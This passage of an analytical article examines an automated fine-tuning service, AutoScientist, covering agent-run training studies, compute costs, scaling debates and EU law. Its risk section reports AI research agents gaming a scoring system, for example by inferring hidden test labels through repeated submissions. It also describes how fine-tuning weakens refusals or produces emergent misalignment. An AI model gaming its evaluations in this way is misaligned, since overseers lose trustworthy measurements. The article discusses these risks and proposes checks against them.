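| Trained by a GPT-5.4 agent with AutoTrainHub | 26.94 |
| Official versions from the models' developers | 51.14 |

The agent closed about 45% of the gap between the untrained and official versions with AutoTrainHub, and 36% without it. The official models' developers had far more computing power, but each official model has to handle all seven benchmarks, while the agent trained a separate model for each. AutoScientist's users will probably see smaller gains, because many of them start from models that developers have already trained to follow instructions, such as Llama 3.3 70B.

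In further tests on one of the models, Yu and colleagues removed one part of AutoTrainHub at a time. The score fell from 32.6 to 29.1 without the guidance on data, 24.1 without logging and planning, 24.0 without the guidance on evaluation, and 20.2 without the guidance on training. The agent scored 26.7 without AutoTrainHub, so an incomplete version was sometimes worse than none. The large drop without logging and planning fits the finding by Ning and colleagues that agents need a record of earlier attempts.

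### Does joint optimization add anything?

None of these studies can show what difference it makes to change both the data and the recipe rather than just one. Sinha and colleagues changed only the recipe, and Hugging Face changed only the data. In the AutoTrainHub study, the agent could change both, but the researchers never held either one fixed for comparison. Even an agent without the guidance on data could change the data.

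The NanoChat run provides some evidence that one change can depend on another. The agents could train on much more text within the time limit only because an earlier trial had made the code faster. But this dependence involved the amount of text, not its content. The agents also found the two changes one after the other, which suggests that a step-by-step search can sometimes exploit this kind of dependence too.

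A direct test would run four searches on the same datasets and base models, with ten training runs for each search:

- **Data only:** the agent changes the data and keeps a standard recipe.
- **Recipe only:** the agent changes the recipe and keeps the original data.
- **Two stages:** the agent spends five runs choosing the data, then five choosing the recipe.
- **Joint:** the agent can change both in every run.

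All four would use the same agent and the same records of earlier jobs. A final test would compare the winning models on new prompts, so that a lucky score during the search could not decide the result.

The joint search should beat the data-only and recipe-only searches even if data and recipe don't interact, because it can improve both. The important comparison is therefore with the two-stage search. Suppose better data alone adds 5 points to the win rate and a better recipe alone adds 4. If the effects add up, a two-stage search gains 9 points. If the joint search gains 12, the extra 3 points come from choosing data and recipe together.

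Three points would be hard to detect on a single dataset. If the difference between the two searches varied from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 6 points, the number of datasets needed would be:

(2.8 × 6 / 3)² ≈ 31.4, so 32 datasets

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running four searches of ten runs each on 32 datasets would take 1,280 training runs, slightly more than the 1,197 main trials by Ning and colleagues. Adaption is well placed to run this test because it could hold the data or the recipe fixed in its own software. If the two-stage search did just as well, customers could get the same benefit from a data-cleaning tool followed by an ordinary settings optimizer.

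### Inventing methods for many models

Tuning a model means finding data and settings for one job, while improving a training method helps everyone who uses it. For example, AutoScientist can choose a LoRA rank of 16 or 64 for a bookkeeping model, but someone had to invent LoRA first, and engineers have since used it on thousands of models. Better methods can also speed up research. If a new method cuts the computing needed for each training run by 10%, a lab can run 11% more experiments for the same money. A second improvement of the same size brings the total to 23%.

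Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find a new method. Their problem was how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. Anthropic studies this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two chat answers was better, and a model with 4 billion learned from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

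gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% with correct labels, recovering 0.23 of the gap means an accuracy of 64.6%. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which would be 79.4% in this example. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

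The comparison was uneven because the agents could invent methods while the researchers tuned existing ones, and 800 hours is much more than two people can work in a week. The agents could also submit an unlimited number of answers for scoring, so their result partly reflects repeated testing, and some of them exploited the scoring system.

As a better check, the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best method also worked for checking mathematics and computer code, while the other worked only for mathematics. They then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers think they may have applied the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of particular models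 and datasets.

Wen and colleagues also found that a fixed workflow made their agents perform worse, while AutoTrainHub's rules made agents perform better. This may be because AutoTrainHub mainly prevents practical errors in data and testing, whereas the fixed workflow forced agents to plan and run a full experiment before trying the idea in a small test. The workflow finding is the weaker of the two because it comes from preliminary tests.

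*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve machine-learning systems in ways that generalize. In each of the 140 tasks, an agent must improve one component, such as the optimizer or the loss function, and the new version is then measured in at least three settings. The benchmark fixes shared choices such as the number of epochs, and limits model size so that the agent cannot win with a bigger model. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, averaged 36.0, while the best published human methods averaged 42.6. It beat those methods in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization.

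The comparison was demanding because it set agents with at most three tests against the best work of specialists. The agents came closer than their average first-attempt scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 28.1 to 36.0 after feedback. But giving agents more computing power did not reliably produce general methods. In two kinds of extended search, scores held steady or rose in the settings the agents could see but fell in a hidden one. Expert reviewers found that most submissions recombined parts of the methods the agents had been shown.

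In another test, Lyu and colleagues let the agents decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing among experiments of different sizes. Four of the five models generally did worse than under the standard rules. However, these models date from early 2026, and newer ones are much better at choosing experiments.

### Progress in AI research as a whole

*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures how well a model chooses experiments. The model receives one of eight open-ended AI research problems, designs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code, so a model can't score higher just by programming better. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

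Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as these best attempts. It would need about 43 hours of computing to reach a score that the expert reached with 100. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. The model is probably more efficient than the experts, but its lead could be small. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

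This result makes AutoScientist's premise more plausible, because a search that allows only a few training runs depends on choosing them well. But someone has already chosen the problem in *TasteVal*, just as an AutoScientist user chooses the job. Models seem weaker at deciding which problems are worth studying. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models try to identify which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

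Benchmarks can't show whether these skills speed up a real laboratory. The independent evaluator METR (2026) examined that question in September, before Claude Opus 5.5 came out. It tested the model on five difficult tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget.

METR asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The preliminary evaluation relied mainly on the model's ability to complete long, difficult tasks, which is only indirect evidence about the company's pace of work. METR tested the model over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

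Both questions concern research and development at a company that builds its own models, which goes well beyond what AutoScientist does. A fine-tuning service could work very well without speeding up that research, since a better bookkeeping model doesn't make the next base model easier to train.

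## Does it bring frontier training outside the large labs?

AutoScientist brings one kind of advanced training to people outside the large labs, namely the fine-tuning of large open-weight models. It does not pretrain models, so its users still depend on the companies that do. Adaption's claim is therefore true or false depending on what "frontier training" means:

| Meaning | What it takes | Does AutoScientist do it? |
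|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a leading model | Thousands of processors and usually hundreds of millions of dollars | No |
| Fine-tuning a large open-weight model | A dataset, a good recipe and rented processors | Yes |
| Leading performance on one narrow task | A model that beats the best available ones at that task | Possibly, but the published win rates don't test it |

The published win rates compare a model with its own base, which may be far from the best available. Suppose a hospital's base model wins 30% of comparisons with the best model the hospital could rent, and fine-tuning then gives it a 64% win rate against the base, AutoScientist's average at launch. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds against the rented model would be:

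(30 / 70) × (64 / 36) = 0.76

That is a win rate of 43%, so the hospital would still do better to rent. The fine-tuned model would match the rented one only if its base model already won 36% of comparisons with the rented one.

### Is expertise the barrier?

Adaption's argument starts from a shortage of experts. In its launch post of May 2026, the company put their number at under 1,000. In her talk about four weeks later, Hooker estimated that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide have the skills to train frontier models at scale. Both are rough estimates, and the difference may only reflect different definitions of an expert.

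Hooker said that people usually join this group through the right PhD programme and then the right industry lab. She called this "the unreasonably narrow path", a phrase she borrowed from the researcher Rosanne Liu. In her view, much of what the experts know is which configurations work, and they learn this through a kind of apprenticeship. An automated search can find those configurations by trial and error. A doctor or biologist could then start with a question from their own field instead of spending years learning to train models. Hooker expects cheaper experiments to change which questions people ask, as well as how many.

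But the scarce experts in this argument do a different job from the one AutoScientist automates. Pretraining a leading model means keeping thousands of processors working together for weeks and deciding what goes into trillions of tokens of text. AutoScientist chooses data and settings for much smaller runs on finished models. Probably far more than 5,000 people can do that, though fewer can do it well. Even the recipes written by Adaption's own staff averaged a win rate of only 48%.

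### Is computing power the barrier?

The usual reply to Adaption is that outsiders lack money and computing power more than knowledge. In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2023 it spent almost $200 million on computing power for Gemini Ultra, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the training cost of current frontier systems at hundreds of millions of dollars.

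Spending by whole companies has grown even larger. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Adaption's $50 million in seed funding would cover about 11 hours of spending at that rate.

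Whether expertise or compute matters more depends on the kind of training, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that an H100 processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and LoRA takes somewhat fewer. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, for two epochs, then requires at most:

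6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This takes about 29 processor-hours and costs just under $60. Even if a fine-tuning service charged five times as much, a five-run search would cost about $1,500. A week of an experienced engineer's time can easily cost more than that. Adaption is therefore right that expertise is the larger expense for fine-tuning on this scale.

A pretraining run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2.4 million times as much compute as that single fine-tuning run. Under the same assumptions, it takes 69 million processor-hours and costs about $140 million, not including staff, data or failed experiments. Knowing the best learning rate would make little difference to someone who can't afford that much compute.

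Hooker herself told her audience that removing the expertise barrier would achieve little if the user of an automated agent still had to supply 10,000 graphics processors. At $2 an hour each, those would cost $480,000 a day.

Adaption's free processors help people who want to fine-tune a model, but only during the beta. For the longer term, Hooker argues that making pretrained models larger is no longer the best use of additional compute. Large pretraining runs need many processors in one data centre, but other uses, such as running a model for longer on a hard question, can be spread over several places. If those uses now give better returns, owning the biggest cluster is less of an advantage.

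### The case against scaling

Hooker made this argument at greater length in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which is about rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

The later essay begins with small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Small models overtook larger ones so regularly that she considers it a trend.

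These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to quality, but they are weaker evidence about the cost of training. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used 3.5 trillion. Falcon had 22 times as many weights but needed only about five times as much compute to train. The smaller model is much cheaper for users to run, but training it was still far beyond the means of most universities.

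Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to methods that add little training compute. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Others include fine-tuning on instructions, step-by-step reasoning, and letting a model look up documents. She finds it puzzling that models need so many weights, since researchers can remove most of them after training with little loss in performance. But a network may need the extra weights while it is learning.

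Her criticism of scaling laws is more important for Adaption's case. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past results, that predicts how performance improves with model size, data and compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such patterns have held over six orders of magnitude of model size. Hooker objects that they reliably predict only pretraining loss. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's blog post, quotes her describing the results for tasks people care about as "murky or inconsistent". Many of the laws also rest on few data points. The safety report likewise cautions that scaling laws predict technical measures, not value to users. It cites GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as scaling laws suggested but which OpenAI discontinued.

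Hooker expects future gains to come from compute used while a model is answering, synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and better interfaces. These closely match Adaption's three research areas. She also argues that the race for scale pushed universities out of AI research and led industry labs to stop publishing. If scaling now brings smaller gains, people without large clusters have a better chance of contributing.

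### Pretraining sped up in 2026

A year after the essay, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published new evidence on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the losses of the company's base models. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text outside the training data. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the models assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

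Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown. Under a typical law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss, the part that training can still eliminate, by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 10%, the removable loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and then to 0.405, so the second increase brings a smaller gain.

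Hooker's account fits the earlier period well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

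The record for 2026 fits Hooker's account less well. Mowshowitz describes a huge leap in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, with another gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal model. Pachocki also disagrees with Hooker about where the gains come from. He thinks most other techniques harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced, and that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes a position between the two, that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. If that is right, an AutoScientist user whose base model lacks the necessary knowledge gains more from a better base model than from a better training recipe.

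OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether bigger runs or better methods caused the acceleration, because it plots loss against release date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that both contributed. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used spare compute for several larger runs. If so, part of the jump was a delayed gain from scaling, which Hooker considers less and less rewarding. The timing fits, but gw presents the explanation as a hypothesis, open to better alternatives.

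The measurements also call for caution because the test text is a small amount of OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Two broader indices of capability show no comparable break. METR researchers think this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). That explanation is also tentative, but the missing break fits Hooker's point that a lower loss does not translate neatly into better performance.

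She also predicted that frontier labs would not make their pretrained models another four times larger without a new architecture. This remains untested, since Pachocki's losses don't show how large the models are. Even if she is right, training could still become more expensive, because labs can spend more on data or reinforcement learning.

### Better methods still need compute

Some of the best support for Hooker comes from Anthropic, one of the largest labs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*,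 backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

A small experiment supports Adaption's emphasis on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the proportions could be different at the frontier. The experiment also tested pretraining data, whereas AutoScientist does specialised fine-tuning.

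Kaplan nonetheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with what he says about algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A lab may try hundreds of methods to find the one that makes its next model cheaper to train, and the compute total for the final run doesn't include those trials.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship:

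software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. Multiplying it by ten without adding any compute raises progress by a factor of about 3.5. By this formula, a group with a thousandth of a large lab's research compute would need about 285 times as much labour to progress as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and Tadepalli applies the formula to changes within one company, so the number is only an illustration. Automating expertise also helps the large labs, because they can use the same kind of agents and have far more compute for testing the agents' ideas.

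Outsiders therefore benefit from algorithmic progress mainly when someone publishes the methods or releases a model that uses them. They can then reach a given level of performance at a lower cost, while the labs use the same methods to move further ahead.

### Dependence on other companies' models

Every AutoScientist run starts from a model that another company paid to pretrain. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so AutoScientist cannot start from those. Together AI names Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5-397B as examples of the large models it supports. These come from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, respectively.

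Users can keep the weights they have already downloaded, whatever these companies do next. But if the companies stopped releasing new weights, AutoScientist would have to work with ageing base models, and its results would gradually fall behind those of the closed labs. Adaption could not easily train replacements itself, since one large pretraining run might cost more than all the funding it announced in February.

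Politics could also limit the choice of base model. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work. If the government adopted the recommendation, fine-tuning a Chinese model in America would probably not make it exempt, because a LoRA adapter runs on top of the original weights. A contractor that used an adapted Qwen model would have to start again from a model such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The contractor could reuse the dataset but not the adapter, and AutoScientist could make the switch easier by repeating the search on the new base.

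Distillation also makes small models depend, less visibly, on larger ones. A member of Hooker's audience objected that small models often get their abilities from larger teacher models, which someone still has to pay for. Hooker accepted that frontier models remain large, and said she was not recommending that everyone use a model with 0.8 billion parameters. She expects more equal competition among builders who work near the current upper end of model size. That claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that frontier training will move outside the large labs.

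### Other ways to fine-tune

Together AI's customers can fine-tune the same kinds of large open-weight models as AutoScientist users, without going through Adaption. They can see when a run is expected to finish and export the result directly to Hugging Face, but they have to improve the data and training recipe themselves.

Tinker, which the startup Thinking Machines Lab released in October 2025, gives users more control than AutoScientist. The user writes the training loop in Python, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own processors. A researcher can try an unusual loss function or set up reinforcement learning, whereas the known public AutoScientist models all use SFT. Like AutoScientist, Tinker relies on LoRA and open-weight models, so it also depends on other companies' pretraining. Tinker users don't have to manage a cluster, but they still need to know how to train a model, and AutoScientist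 is supposed to replace that knowledge.

Hugging Face came closer to Adaption's idea in December 2025, when it published instructions that let general coding agents such as Claude Code run fine-tuning jobs. The user describes the desired model in ordinary language, and the agent checks the dataset, selects hardware, estimates the cost and starts the job on machines rented from Hugging Face. Anyone can read and edit the instructions, while Adaption keeps its search procedure private. However, AutoScientist reworks the data and repeats the cycle by default, whereas an agent with general instructions may stop after one run unless the user asks for more.

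Prices are hard to compare because the services include different things. Adaption's 30 days of free use were due to end in mid-June. With Tinker or Hugging Face, the user pays for the computing, including failed runs. A skilled engineer who needs two attempts may spend less on those services than on an automated search that makes five. A beginner could easily spend more, or give up with a model that is worse than the one they started with.

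General coding agents are probably the more serious competition for Adaption. As they get better at choosing experiments, users can have one run the whole training cycle on any rented hardware. Adaption's advantage would then have to come from its records of earlier jobs, which might let AutoScientist start from better recipes than a general agent would choose.

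## What are the risks of automated retraining?

Retraining can make a model less safe even when the user only wants a better bookkeeping or medical assistant. The model may refuse fewer harmful requests, behave differently on subjects the training data never covered, or learn to score well with the judge model instead of doing the job well. Training a model by hand carries the same risks, but automation adds to them because the software makes many choices that nobody inspects, all to raise one score. No one appears to have published a safety test of a model trained with AutoScientist, so the evidence comes from other fine-tuning experiments.

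### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a poison. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can undo some of this training even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in two small open-weight models, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, sentiment labels or computer code, the models complied with more harmful requests than before. The increase was larger when the data included some harmful examples.

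Retraining a model on 100 harmless examples can be enough to severely degrade its safety, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites several earlier studies. Content filters don't help because they screen for toxic text, which these examples don't contain. The paper proposes scoring each training example by how much it threatens the model's safety.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, across three models that accept speech, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers had filtered these recordings by proximity, presumably to harmful material, so this result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical dataset.

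*Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem as a form of catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting can still happen with LoRA, but removing the adapter reverses the damage by restoring the base model.

The datasets in Adaption's launch experiment had at least 5,000 examples, far more than 100. A loss of safety would probably not show up in the win rate, because a test set of bookkeeping questions contains few or no harmful requests. Suppose one adapted model has a win rate of 64% and complies with 40 out of 100 harmful requests, while another has a win rate of 62% and complies with three. A search guided only by win rate would keep the first model.

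### Narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere

Emergent misalignment is when a fine-tuned model starts giving harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions unrelated to its training. This goes beyond weakened refusals, where the model complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports their results as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The misalignment therefore depended on what the examples implied about the code writer's intentions as well as on the code itself.

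*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the base of two published AutoScientist models. The researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial data, then compared it with the original:

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 |
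| Score on MASK, an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% |

They then tried to repair the model by steering, which means adjusting its internal activity while it answers. Two versions of the method that pushed it towards honesty raised its honesty score above the original level, but 24% and 21% of its answers were still misaligned. One of the two AutoScientist models built on Llama 3.3 70B is huyxdang's finance model. Nothing suggests that its training data contained reckless advice, but a user with a large dataset might not notice if some of it did.

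Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes the effects to a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, which exist before fine-tuning and work somewhat like a character the model can adopt. Blocking these patterns during training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misalignment.

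A gentler training recipe may not prevent emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that earlier work found it across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. The published AutoScientist recipes use higher ranks, 16 or 64. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and had better alignment outside it. If that holds for other datasets, AutoScientist would have to change the data to solve the problem.

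When it rewrites data, Adaptive Data could remove bad advice or label it as an example of what to avoid, but it could also drop the context that made an example harmless. Suppose a security teacher uploads flawed code with a note asking students to find the mistake. If the rewritten prompt asks only for a working login page, the flawed code is presented as a correct answer. This resembles the difference between Betley and colleagues' two datasets.

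### A search can learn to please the judge

A score becomes less reliable when a system optimizes for it. Economists have known a version of this problem as Goodhart's law since the 1970s. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one, shows how inventive such a system can be.

The agents could not see the correct labels for the test examples, but they could submit predictions and receive a score. Some used the score to work out the labels. An agent picked an example it was unsure about, submitted both possible answers in turn, and left all its other predictions unchanged. Whichever submission scored higher had the right label. Others trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next generation.

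The agents also found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could do well without checking any reasoning. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. They also ran the code to see whether it worked, instead of solving the problem they were given.

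None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the test environment. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts even worked on test questions meant to differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

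If five iterations is the usual limit, AutoScientist has fewer chances to exploit its score in a single job. But it also draws on experience from earlier jobs, so if the same judge scores thousands of jobs, recipes and styles that the judge scores highly could spread from one job to the next. A judge with consistent biases, such as a bias toward headings and lists, is also easier for the search to exploit than correct labels are.

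A search that follows the win rate could make the loss of refusals worse. The medical reasoning model, for example, may have lost some comparisons because it was deliberately cautious, and the search could remove that caution from the next version of the data. No public evidence shows that AutoScientist has done this, but if it had, the training logs would record only a higher win rate.

### Which checks would a user need?

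The most useful safety check is to give the base model and the adapted model the same harmful requests and compare their answers. Testing only the adapted model wouldn't show which problems are new. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also trains a model on matched harmless data, which helps separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. A person should review the differences, because some requests that the base model refused are ones the adapted model should answer. A toxicology model, for example, needs to answer questions about lethal doses.

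| Check | What it can reveal | What Adaption documents publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests before and after training | Weakened refusals | Safety thresholds and content policies for the training data, but no tests of the trained model |
| Ordinary questions outside the task, before and after | Emergent misalignment | No description |
| General-ability tests | Forgotten skills | Win rates on a broader set of prompts from the same field, but not from other fields |
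| A second judge from an unrelated model family | Gains that depend on one judge's preferences | No description for AutoScientist |
| Human review of data and answers | Lost context, factual errors and misplaced confidence | No description, though users can download the data and model and review them |

Adaption may run checks that it has not described. According to Chowdhry's launch report, the company says AutoScientist addresses catastrophic forgetting, among other problems. The table shows only what a customer can confirm from public material.

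Rare problems require many test answers. If a fraction p of a model's answers are misaligned, the chance that n independent answers include none of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time, the rate Betley and colleagues measured, a user who checks 48 answers has about a 5% chance of seeing no misaligned ones. At a rate of 1%, that chance rises to 62%, and the user would need to check 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The questions should also be varied, because Zhang and colleagues found that some questions produce misaligned answers more often than others.

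Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers used one group of benchmarks to guide the search, a second that was kept out of the search, and a third to check that the model kept its general abilities. AutoScientist could organise its tests the same way and reject any candidate that fails a safety or ability test, however high its win rate. The final safety questions would have to stay out of the search, or it could optimise for those too.

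### Deliberate misuse

Someone could also use AutoScientist to make a safe model unsafe on purpose. An audience member raised this after Hooker's talk, and she agreed that wider access to such tools, including open-source ones, carries real risk. She distinguished customization from open release, saying that AutoScientist is meant to give users control of their own models, which they may keep private or within a company. She also argued that restrictions have a downside because they determine who gets to take part. She did not propose a technical way to prevent unsafe changes.

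The case for restrictions is strongest for harms that need only one user. A fraudster can use a model to write convincing scam messages without publishing it, so keeping models private doesn't prevent this. Once the user has downloaded the weights, Adaption can't withdraw them. Automation also lowers the skill required, so a person who would have given up after two failed training runs may now succeed. In practice, Adaption also hasn't kept customization separate from release, since its challenge required entrants to publish their weights.

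One argument for open access is that the base models are already public. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can do it with free software and a small dataset, so closing AutoScientist would barely slow a determined attacker. It would be a bigger obstacle for a hospital or a small-language community with no machine-learning staff. A hosted service can also inspect datasets and refuse suspicious jobs, which is impossible when people train on their own machines. Researchers also need to fine-tune models to study these dangers, as the discovery of emergent misalignment showed.

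The argument for access is fairly convincing about deliberate misuse of models that are already open, provided that Adaption screens the jobs it runs. It is less convincing about accidents. A beginner may not know that training a medical model can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, and so won't test for this. The service could run such a test by default without excluding anyone.

### Who is responsible under EU law?

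The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The provider's duties include documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not settle who is responsible after someone else fine-tunes the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this question.

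According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the changes and the added data, normally cover only the modification. If the original model is classified as having systemic risk, the modified version is too, and its provider must notify the Commission.

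If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The lower figure is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. A small LoRA run comes nowhere near it. *Adaptive Math 2* had 1,306 examples and five epochs. If each example had 1,000 tokens, and counting the 17 billion parameters that Llama 4 Scout uses per token, the run took about:

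6 × 17 billion × 6.53 million = 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower threshold is about 50,000 times as high. Even the 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier cost estimate would reach only about 1/800 of it, and five such runs together would reach about 1/160.

If a larger job did cross the threshold, the user would probably be the provider, not Adaption. Under the guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then markets it is the provider, and control over the weights may be a factor in deciding who modified a model. The rules can also apply to a model kept in-house, because internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

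Below the threshold, the original developer remains the provider of the base model, but a company that builds the adapted model into a product may still have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. An exception, which a small company could easily miss, applies if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Whoever builds the model into a product for that market then counts as the model's provider, however little training they did. AutoScientist users in Europe should therefore read the base model's licence before they start.

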